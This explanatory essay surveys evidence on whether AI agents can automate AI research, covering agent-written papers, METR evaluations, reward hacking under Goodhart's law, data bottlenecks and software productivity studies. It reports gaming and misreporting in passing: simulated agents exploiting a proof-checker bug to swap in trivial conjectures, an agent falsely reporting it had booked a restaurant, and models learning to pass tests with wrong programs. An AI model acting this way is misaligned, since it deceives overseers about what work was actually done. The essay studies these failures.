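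Both papers scored higher for originality than for quality. The Personas agent found something that Africa considered significant, but built its paper around something else. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Two papers and an older model

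Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents would fail. Before the runs, the team's collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would be rejected 49% of the time. The detailed logs are better evidence than the number of rejections, because the same mistakes appeared in both main runs and in two pilot runs on the same questions.

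The study also has no human control group. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody knows how well a good researcher would have done in six days. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and to the reasoning, and the agents had time and money left to improve both.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, co-authored the original TabPFN paper and reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely in the near future. They have released the reviews and logs, so others can check their interpretation. The AI reviewers, which had no stake in the original papers, didn't recommend the final versions either.

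A different model made many of the same mistakes. The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's program for running agents. That agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, though it did find a real dataset of the kind the question called for. It mismanaged its money in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for the paper.

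The budget may therefore have held this agent back, and it was small by the standards of an AI company. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, or $14,400 over six days. That is almost five times each agent's budget. A larger budget would probably have helped the Opus agents less, since they left more than half of theirs unspent.

Better instructions are another possible remedy. Eleven of the twelve collaborators who made predictions thought that a better scaffold (the program and instructions around the model) would or might make up for a failure. So far, letting the model reason for longer has improved the literature reviews and the writing, but the rule about exploring for 48 hours didn't work. When the team asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example.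 The team never gave the agents the option of reporting no publishable result. Requiring a paper encourages agents to write up failures as findings, so letting them abstain might at least have prevented the overblown conclusion about TabPFN.

The largest uncertainty is about newer models. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Opus. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

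### METR's tests of judgement

As part of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested more recent models on work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, whose own job is designing evaluations, scored the designs. The task is demanding. A good design has to measure something that matters and resist cheating, and a program can't easily check either. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

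The models had nevertheless improved. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness, because a design can be competent and still not be worth the time to run. The number of useful designs would then stay at zero while the models improved considerably, and might later rise quickly.

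A count of zero is also stronger evidence of a low success rate if METR scored many designs, but Newsroom America doesn't report how many it scored. Zero out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%, and zero out of a hundred with a rate of up to about 3%.

The other task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse at it than people. This tests whether a model can recognise good work, which matters for automated research because an agent that judges its own results well could discard the bad ones and try again. Kirgis and colleagues were somewhat hopeful about this because the AI reviewers in their study were much better at finding faults than the agents were at repairing them. Developers might use such reviewers to train better research agents. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right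 both times. The models' poor performance on METR's philosophy task is a reason for caution, though philosophy and machine learning may require different kinds of judgement.

Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks like these. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" and reports early evidence from another test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

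### Ten alignment failures with a score

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme got a very different result in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve the model's results on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures.

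An agent could achieve this by finding tricks that work only on those benchmarks, so the researchers ran further tests. The improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark, to audits of the model's behaviour in longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had found methods that work more generally, which is a real research result.

The researchers also gave 28 experienced colleagues up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. However, each person's method was "one-shot", with no chance to revise it after seeing results, whereas the comparison used the best of what the agents had found. If an agent's ideas were on average no better than a person's, the best of 50 would still beat a single idea from the person 98% of the time. Being able to try many ideas easily is an advantage, but it depends on having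 a score that shows which one worked.

The TabPFN agent also had numbers to aim for. Its alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent could calculate such a score as easily as the agents in Anthropic's study could run a safety benchmark, but it also had to choose which data would make a fair test, and it chose badly. In Anthropic's study, the people who built the benchmarks had already decided which behaviours count as failures, how to measure them and, in effect, what would count as an improvement.

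In the same study, agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. Where a reliable score exists, expert guidance on what to try may add little, because an agent can find out what works by itself. This makes it likely, as the study concludes, that companies can soon automate a good deal of safety research on known failures. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

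Alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating these tasks is dangerous because the work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned a system when they hadn't.

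The shadow evaluations somewhat support this argument. The TabPFN agent honestly reported a sweeping conclusion that its evidence didn't justify. Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, noticed at once. The agents' own reviewers mostly gave "Weak Reject", one step short of acceptance, to papers that the experts rejected outright. A similar mistake would have been more likely to go unnoticed on a question that no expert had already studied.

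### The cost of supplying the judgement

The agents could search the literature, propose ideas, write code and repair broken machines. They were much worse at deciding how thoroughly to test an idea before dropping it, when to abandon a whole approach, and whether an experiment's results were worth publishing. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports a similar pattern inside OpenAI, where agents complete 69% of communication tasks but struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

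As long as this is true, AI can't produce its successor without human direction, but it can speed up the people who provide that direction. In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team with 60% of its people and all of its agents is as good as a full team without agents, each person is doing the work of about 1.7 people. The question was hypothetical, so the figure is rough, but researchers evidently value agents even though they need supervision.

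The possible speed-up depends on how much of an expert's time the judgement takes. Some of the corrections in the reviews are short. For example, Nguyen asked for more real datasets and for a comparison with a rival method's published code instead of the agent's imitation of it, and a supervisor could have asked for both in a minute on the first day.

Finding out what was wrong took much longer. Africa wrote that the prose of the Personas paper often obscured "what was actually done and found", and Kirgis and colleagues say that experts need days to grade a project in such depth. If an expert needs two days to check each six-day project, one person can supervise at most three agents at a time, however many the company can afford to run. If each check took two hours, the same person could supervise 24 agents in eight-hour working days. Clearer writing by agents would therefore raise the limit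 even if their judgement didn't improve.

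## Why gains on checkable tasks may not spread: "lossy self-improvement"

Developers could train agents to have research judgement if a program could score it as reliably as programs score code, but nobody has written such a program. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who teaches a course on refining language models after their initial training, doubts that agents will get around this problem soon. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to developing their successors but argues that the process loses too much to produce a fast takeoff.

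Lambert argues that self-improvement can run away only if models can keep producing better models, each generation improves by more than the last, and the process does not lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions and expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

The essay doesn't specify a scale for that forecast, so it is hard to test. Epoch's index has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, but that line is equivalent to a roughly sevenfold gain in training computation every year, which is exponential. (A single line fits Anthropic's own index less well, because the slope roughly doubled in October 2025.) Lambert could therefore be right about the shape of the curve even if change is very fast. He expects the next few years to be momentous and socially destabilising, and he allows that AI may soon be able to replace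 most remote workers.

### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Lambert's argument owes much to Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In October 2011, Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article disputing Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) contrasts Kurzweil's accelerating returns with what Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about the brain, the harder it becomes to understand. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their reason, which is that a computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined every structure in the brain for a particular job, so knowing how one circuit works may not help much with the next. Kling thinks cancer and macroeconomics pose a similar problem.

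According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. He considered all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he gave no comparable measures of progress, so readers can't tell whether slow progress would be too slow. The third route has since gone much better than he expected, since engineers built today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain.

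Lambert applies the same brake to the training of leading models, where a change that improves a model's mathematics can damage its writing. If any two parts of the training process can interfere with each other, a process with 10 parts has 45 pairs to check, and one with 20 parts has 190. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else.

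He also quotes a passage about how patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence because every patent counts equally, whether it is for the transistor or a hinge.

People can sometimes avoid complexity. *Against the burden of knowledge* points out that a software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning how to make one. The manufacturer has already dealt with that complexity. But the developers of a leading model are in the manufacturer's position, so they can avoid less of it than their customers can.

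### Practice needs a score

Lambert's main objection is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. His example is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, its average prediction error on unseen text. A single number is an excellent target, but a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful to the people who pay for it. Lambert writes that the best researchers get many ideas to work together, which means improving many measures at once. While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, enthusiasts promised that "AutoML" would design models automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

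Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it strengthens whatever scores well and can't train a model on tasks that have no score. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A company can therefore have a model generate many problems, keep the ones with verified answers, and train the next model on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in an AI newsletter, also describes having a model practise in a virtual environment that works like a video game and rewards good outcomes. AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours by playing against itself.

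Suppose instead that a model recommends business strategies, and each takes a year to succeed or fail. Ten thousand copies of the model could each try a different strategy at once, but the first score would still take a year. When people disagree about the outcome, the score may come quickly but is unreliable. If two editors disagree about which of two essays is better, a model trained on one editor's verdicts partly learns that editor's taste.

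Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, adds in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the internet provides better training material for programming than for other jobs, because code online is the work itself, while most text about other jobs only describes the work. Learning from descriptions is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed reports that Claude can write compellingly about strategy for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Records of how people carried out months-long projects are also scarce, and *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that this could significantly delay the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*.

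### Goodhart's law

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and rewards every program that passes a set of tests. All correct programs pass, but so do 5% of wrong ones.

| Share of the model's programs that are correct | Share that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
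|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 17% |

Nearly every reward on easy tasks goes to a correct program, but on the hardest tasks, where the model has most to learn, five out of six rewards go to wrong ones. The model may then learn to write wrong programs that pass the tests. If it does, the share of wrong programs that pass will rise above 5% as training continues, and the tests will become less informative.

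Agents can also exploit flaws in how their work is scored. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might progress beyond human level, describes a simulated conference at which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

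Reed fears that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would make the same mistake on a much larger scale. Its scores would approach superintelligence, but its abilities wouldn't carry over to the outside world. As evidence, he cites the benchmark code that passed automatic grading but that maintainers would have rejected. He adds that in some fields the right score doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a new product until they have had the chance to buy it, so no simulator can supply the answer in advance.

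This argument is much stronger for other industries than for AI research. A laboratory that wants better AI researchers does the same research itself, so it can see whether an agent's new training method produces a better model. Leading laboratories also learn from customers, since they sell their models to millions of people. But Reed's point counts against the idea that a laboratory could automate its own research and then, within months and without experience outside the data centre, master drug development or managing a large company.

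### Setting tasks and sharing out chips

Lambert also doubts that a company can direct 10,000 agents at one problem. A researcher who sets four tasks in an eight-hour day has two hours for each, including the time to read the results. With 40 tasks that falls to 12 minutes, and with 400 to 72 seconds. Lambert thinks few people could come up with that many tasks.

A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". Human attention would stop being the limit if agents set one another's tasks. Lambert expects the models to run short of good tasks too, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Trammell worries about the same duplication, which would lessen if developers made their agents more varied.

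The last of Lambert's frictions is organisational. Small optimisations, which he puts at under a million dollars a day, can go ahead without much argument, but managers have to decide which expensive ideas get the chips. Lambert calls this a minor drag on progress that will never disappear. "Never" seems too strong, because if an AI kept picking better experiments than the managers did, a company with fast-moving competitors would have good reason to let it choose.

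### Learning on the job

People acquire much of their judgement through experience, which today's agents mostly don't retain. After training, the developer freezes the model's weights. What the agent then learns during a task stays in its context, the text it is working with, and is lost when the session ends unless the agent saves it somewhere. Bostrom's comparison to a recruit who is always on their first day is fair. Suppose a new employee needs ten corrections in the first week and one in each later week, for a total of 59 over 50 weeks. An agent that started afresh every week would need 500 over the same period.

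Notes can close part of this gap. In a comment under Lambert's essay, someone posting as an AI agent describes a list of rules it keeps, each added after a mistake. It added Rule 8 after reporting that it had booked a restaurant when it had only sent a request. The commenter says each rule preserves some of the lesson but loses the context that made it matter. An agent with Rule 8 might check its next restaurant booking carefully and still report that it had delivered a parcel when it had only ordered a courier.

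A more thorough solution would be continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience without losing its older skills. Updating the weights after each job is harder than it sounds, because new training can overwrite what the model already knows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Today's training methods also need far more examples than people do, so a week's experience hardly changes the model. Transformer contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more practice. (The comparison flatters the teenager a little, who has already spent some sixteen years learning how objects and people move.)

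Most of the progress has been in what a model can do with information in its context. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes this kind of learning as needing far fewer examples than training from scratch. Agents can also search stored documents and earlier work, which gives them a memory that outlasts a session. But Genewein and colleagues still count continual learning beyond the length of a context among the large open problems, even in a revision of their June paper recent enough to cite mathematical results from the autumn.

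It is less clear how much training itself has improved. Researchers have measured large yearly drops in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, but Reed suspects that these came mostly from better data and little from better algorithms. Forethought, which disagrees with him about almost everything else, is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved. It argues that human-level efficiency must be possible because people have it, which is true but doesn't show how long it will take to find a way to match it.

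### Can AI make its own training material?

Part of the case against Lambert comes from his own teaching material. He explains in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data, which models generate, began to work in the later stages of training only with models as capable as GPT-4. It then largely replaced human data because it was cheaper and faster to produce. The data shortage had looked permanent to developers of weaker models, but it depended on how capable the models were.

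Training a model on other models' output can degrade it if developers use that output indiscriminately, and some critics think degradation is inevitable. But *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (Gwern, 2025) argues that the practice need not be harmful and can come close to the method behind AlphaZero. The important step is selection. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, and a reliable check identifies the success, the next model can learn from an answer its predecessor would usually have got wrong.

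Outside mathematics and code, someone has to build a way to check a model's work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts slows this work. For example, his company needs people who are very good at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, to train models to resist it. He warned that anyone who rushes the work will "just produce slop".

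AI graders could replace some of these experts, and Forethought expects agents to write detailed marking criteria for softer kinds of work. A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers has the same weakness as the tests in the table, but developers can use more than one. If two such graders make independent mistakes, only 0.25% of wrong answers get past both, and the share of rewards that go to correct answers on the hardest tasks rises from 17% to 80%. That share stays near 17% if both graders are copies of one model with the same blind spots. METR also found that models are worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

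### Skills and learning methods

If skills transferred between domains, many of these checks would be unnecessary. For example, developers wouldn't need a reliable score for legal work if practice at mathematics also made a model better at law. So far there is little evidence of such transfer. Reed notes that developers still build environments to fix one observed weakness at a time, with an engineer spending about a week on each, which would be a poor use of money if skills transferred easily.

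Forethought concedes that trained networks transfer their skills badly but argues that learning methods transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same method can train another network to play it. Developers designed the transformer to process text, and it now handles images and sound. Automated researchers could therefore perfect a learning method on digital tasks, test it on unfamiliar ones such as specialised accounting software or government computer systems, and then use it to learn other jobs from modest amounts of real data.

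The transformer is the better of these examples. Chess and Go both have exact rules, easy practice and an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero's success at both doesn't show that its method works where those conditions are missing. According to a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Transformer cites, self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades rather than hours, because safety and practical considerations limit how fast each round of learning can go.

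The two sides also differ on how long it would take to collect real data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience per job to learn from. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Both estimates could be right, because 300 years of recordings would be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person but far too little for one that learns like today's models.

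### Have the forecasts already counted these losses?

Modellers can answer that their figures already include a complexity brake. The historical estimates of r come from decades in which ideas were getting harder to find, so subtracting more for the same difficulty counts it twice. Forethought adds that software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, so extrapolating that progress doesn't assume an ever-growing supply of data.

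Forethought does accept two losses that past progress may not reflect. First, companies have improved their data largely by collecting the work of better and better experts. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples from scratch. The second loss is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". AI learned today's methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. When it invents a new method, it won't have such material to learn from, so it might match human researchers on the old method but fall behind them on the new one. Forethought would be surprised if these losses together made an explosion take more than twice as long.

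It also argues that a constant slowdown can't stop acceleration. If every doubling of software efficiency took 50% longer, the infinite series of doublings that fits into 110 months at an r of 1.2 would take 165 months, but each doubling would still take only 0.89 times as long as the one before.

But the loss might grow. If it made each successive doubling another 12% slower, it would cancel the acceleration at that value of r. With the more favourable figures that Chan and colleagues use, it would have to add about 31% each time. Neither Lambert nor Forethought has measured the loss. Lambert seems to expect it to grow, since he writes that more computing power and more agents bring more "loss and repetition". Forethought expects it to stay roughly constant, because every new method arrives without a library and no later generation can copy data from better human experts.

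Forethought and Lambert disagree less about the next few years, which Lambert's forecast is mostly about. Forethought thinks that if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, a lack of suitable data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Seven bottlenecks in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues start from human-level AI and ask what could slow progress towards a system that outperforms thousands of experts working together for years. They list seven bottlenecks and call the importance of each an open research question. They don't rank the bottlenecks, but their discussion treats some as more serious than others.

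| Bottleneck | How Genewein and colleagues assess it |
|---|---|
| Too little good data | Possibly a friction, but not a fundamental barrier if computing power can generate more |
| Cost, energy and materials | Major if progress relies on scale alone, marginal if it comes from better algorithms |
| Limits of today's neural networks | At most a friction if developers can keep extending them, though some flaws may require a new approach |
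| Research gets harder | Perhaps only minor |
| Inability to form new concepts | Could hold each system near human level and tie progress to the speed of physical experiments |
| Lack of good evaluations | A serious possibility, and one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement |
| Deliberate slowdown | Plausible, but competition between companies and countries may override it |

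The assessment divides Lambert's case in two. Allen's complexity brake belongs under "research gets harder", which the paper treats lightly. The paper cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. This answers the shortage of researchers well, but the paper acknowledges that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

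Lambert's worry about narrow targets has much stronger support. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or degenerate if evaluations don't improve as fast as the systems they measure, a problem they consider unsolved. AI could help write new tests, but nobody knows how to make a finite set of tests measure general intelligence above the human level. Developers could instead judge systems by their contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, which is harder to exhaust, but feedback on such goals is sparse, so each evaluation would be slow.

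## Software teams: more code, fewer extra products

If agents speed up any industry, it should be software, where their work is easiest to check. The industry also keeps good records, so researchers can follow a gain from the first line of code to the finished product. Developers save their work in small units called commits, then bundle these into a pull request, which colleagues review before merging the change into the product. Developers periodically package the merged changes as a release that users can install.

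### Trials with and without AI

The best-known early experiment measured how long single tasks took. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the projects they were working on. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes a description of the design, in which the developers did 246 tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. They used the code editor Cursor Pro and models from the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 generation, so the result is now out of date.

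METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and they now needed 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI saves a developer 4% of the time on 80 hours of work and 90% on another 20 hours. If the developer submits only the first 80 hours, the measured saving is 4%, but the saving across all 100 hours is 21%.

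METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration" and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. TFD's re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an average speed-up of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, which makes the missing tasks more of a problem.

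Other methods give much higher figures for a narrower quantity. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR technical staff finished the tasks they gave to agents 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without them. It treats this as a soft upper bound on what they gained, because people give agents suitable tasks, including some they would otherwise have skipped. For example, building an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day saves a researcher most of a day only if the chart was worth a day's work.

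METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine published work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

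### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a whole mid-sized software company changed how it works, which a trial of single tasks can't show. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

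The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But output might have risen anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and estimated the general trend from coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. If adopters write 60% more pull requests and those coworkers write 10% more, the estimated gain from AI is 45%, since 1.6 divided by 1.1 is 1.45.

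| Comparison | Pull requests per developer (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, no correction | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, with the trend in each calendar month removed | 1.46 |
| Average since adoption, compared only with people who had not yet adopted | 1.14 to 1.18 |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. They think the estimate in the last row is too low because it counts the steep rise of early 2026 as an effect of the calendar date, though heavier use of AI probably caused much of it. That is plausible, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so productive people may use them more. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

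Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The average gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, and the latter figure is statistically uncertain. AI seems to help less with older code, which fits METR's 2025 result, since the developers in that study worked on mature projects.

A manager who sets a target for pull requests invites people to split their work into smaller pieces. This doesn't seem to have happened. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. (None of this shows that the extra code was worth having. AI-written code can also be wordier, so larger pull requests are weaker evidence than they would once have been.)

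Human review did not keep up with the growth in code. In April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares cover the same period, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

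So reviewers did more work than before, and the company automated the rest, raising the share of pull requests with automated review from 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, even after correcting for size. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in open-source projects, where maintainers close most pull requests written with AI without an explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the project also get their pull requests through faster than core members do.

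Review was therefore a bottleneck, which the company eased by accepting less review. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. But two weeks is too short to find out that a design is hard to maintain or that nobody on the team understands it. If such problems appear in the second or third year, they will offset part of the gain.

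### From code to releases to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the gain further, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied data on who used which AI tools. The study covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own.

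Finding a comparison group was difficult because many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. This keeps hidden users out of the comparison group, but the measured difference also reflects anything else that changed during the year. To check their results, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI and compared their result for autocomplete with earlier field experiments. The results could still overstate an agent's effect if developers adopt it because a big project is about to start.

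The study finds 65% more pull requests with agents that work alongside a developer, which is within the range of 46% to 72% in the middle rows of the company's table. With all three generations of tools, commits increased by 180% but releases by only 30%.

The table applies Amdahl's law to that gap. Its last column shows the share of the work of making a release that each activity would have to account for if that activity sped up by the factor shown and everything else took as long as before.

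| Activity | Growth with all three generations of tools | Share of the work that would give 1.3 times as many releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× | 24% |
| Files changed | 3.9× | 31% |
| Commits | 2.8× | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5× | 38% |

The answers are surprisingly close together, given that the growth figures range from 2.5 to 17.3. Narayanan puts coding and debugging at "maybe one-third" of a software engineer's work, which is in the middle of those answers. If he is right, instant coding would raise the number of releases by at most 50%, and developers already have well over half of that gain. A tool that made all the other work twice as fast would add much more, bringing releases to 2.2 times their old level when combined with the present gain in commits.

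This arithmetic generously treats more code as faster coding, though much of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before. Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. In a single stage with equal weights, even an unlimited supply of code would then raise output by at most 26%.

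Releases are an imperfect measure of what users get. A release with twice as many improvements still counts once, so a team that always releases monthly can't show any gain. The study also misses most of the software that companies write for themselves or for other companies.

The results from four app marketplaces avoid the problem of schedules because they measure new products and their use. New apps have increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the research describes the same gap between app releases and app downloads and reviews. If a store gets 50% more new apps and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets a third less use.

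Either many of the extra apps are poor, or good ones have trouble finding an audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Another reason for caution is that people have only so many hours for apps, so total use could stay level even if the apps got better. And a program that an agent writes for one household benefits that household, but would look like a failure in an app store.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

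Some software projects are almost entirely coding. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript, in a different programming language. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and the original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. The agents took 11 days, with Sumner supervising.

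Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran mainly on an early version of the company's model Fable 5. The year is also his own estimate of work that nobody did. But his account is unusually detailed and explains a good deal about why it worked.

Bun's old language, Zig, requires programmers to free memory themselves at the right time, and mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. Rust, the new language, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files, then on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, agents were undoing one another's work in the shared repository. He banned the commands that caused this and split the work across four copies of the code,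 with 16 agents on each.

One agent translated a file, and at least two others looked for faults in the result. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. They then spent days fixing compiler errors and test failures. When the same kind of mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand.

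The agents never had to decide what to build, because the old program already defined the right behaviour. They also had a good set of tests, with about a million checks, which worked on both the old and new versions because it was written in TypeScript. The old program supplied 1,448 tasks and a list of failing tests supplied the rest, so nobody had to think of enough useful tasks for hundreds of agents, which Lambert doubts people can do.

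Releasing the Rust version still took longer than writing it. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined it on 19 July, 76 days after the work began, and found it running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and so on millions of devices. But Bun's other users could get it only as a test version. Writing the code in 11 days instead of a year is a 33-fold gain. If a team of people would also have needed the other 65 days before an ordinary release, the whole project became at most 5.7 times as fast, and less if the wait continued after 19 July.

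Even a fivefold gain is far above the 1.3-fold growth in releases on GitHub, though it would not have shown up in a count of releases. The rewrite added more than a million lines of code but had not led to an ordinary release by mid-July. It was meant to reduce crashes, which a count of new products would not measure.

Few projects start with a complete, working example of the program to be built. But companies have a lot of old software they would like to move to newer languages, and some of it has good tests. The estimate that coding makes up a third of the job is much too low for this kind of work.

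### "AI as normal technology"

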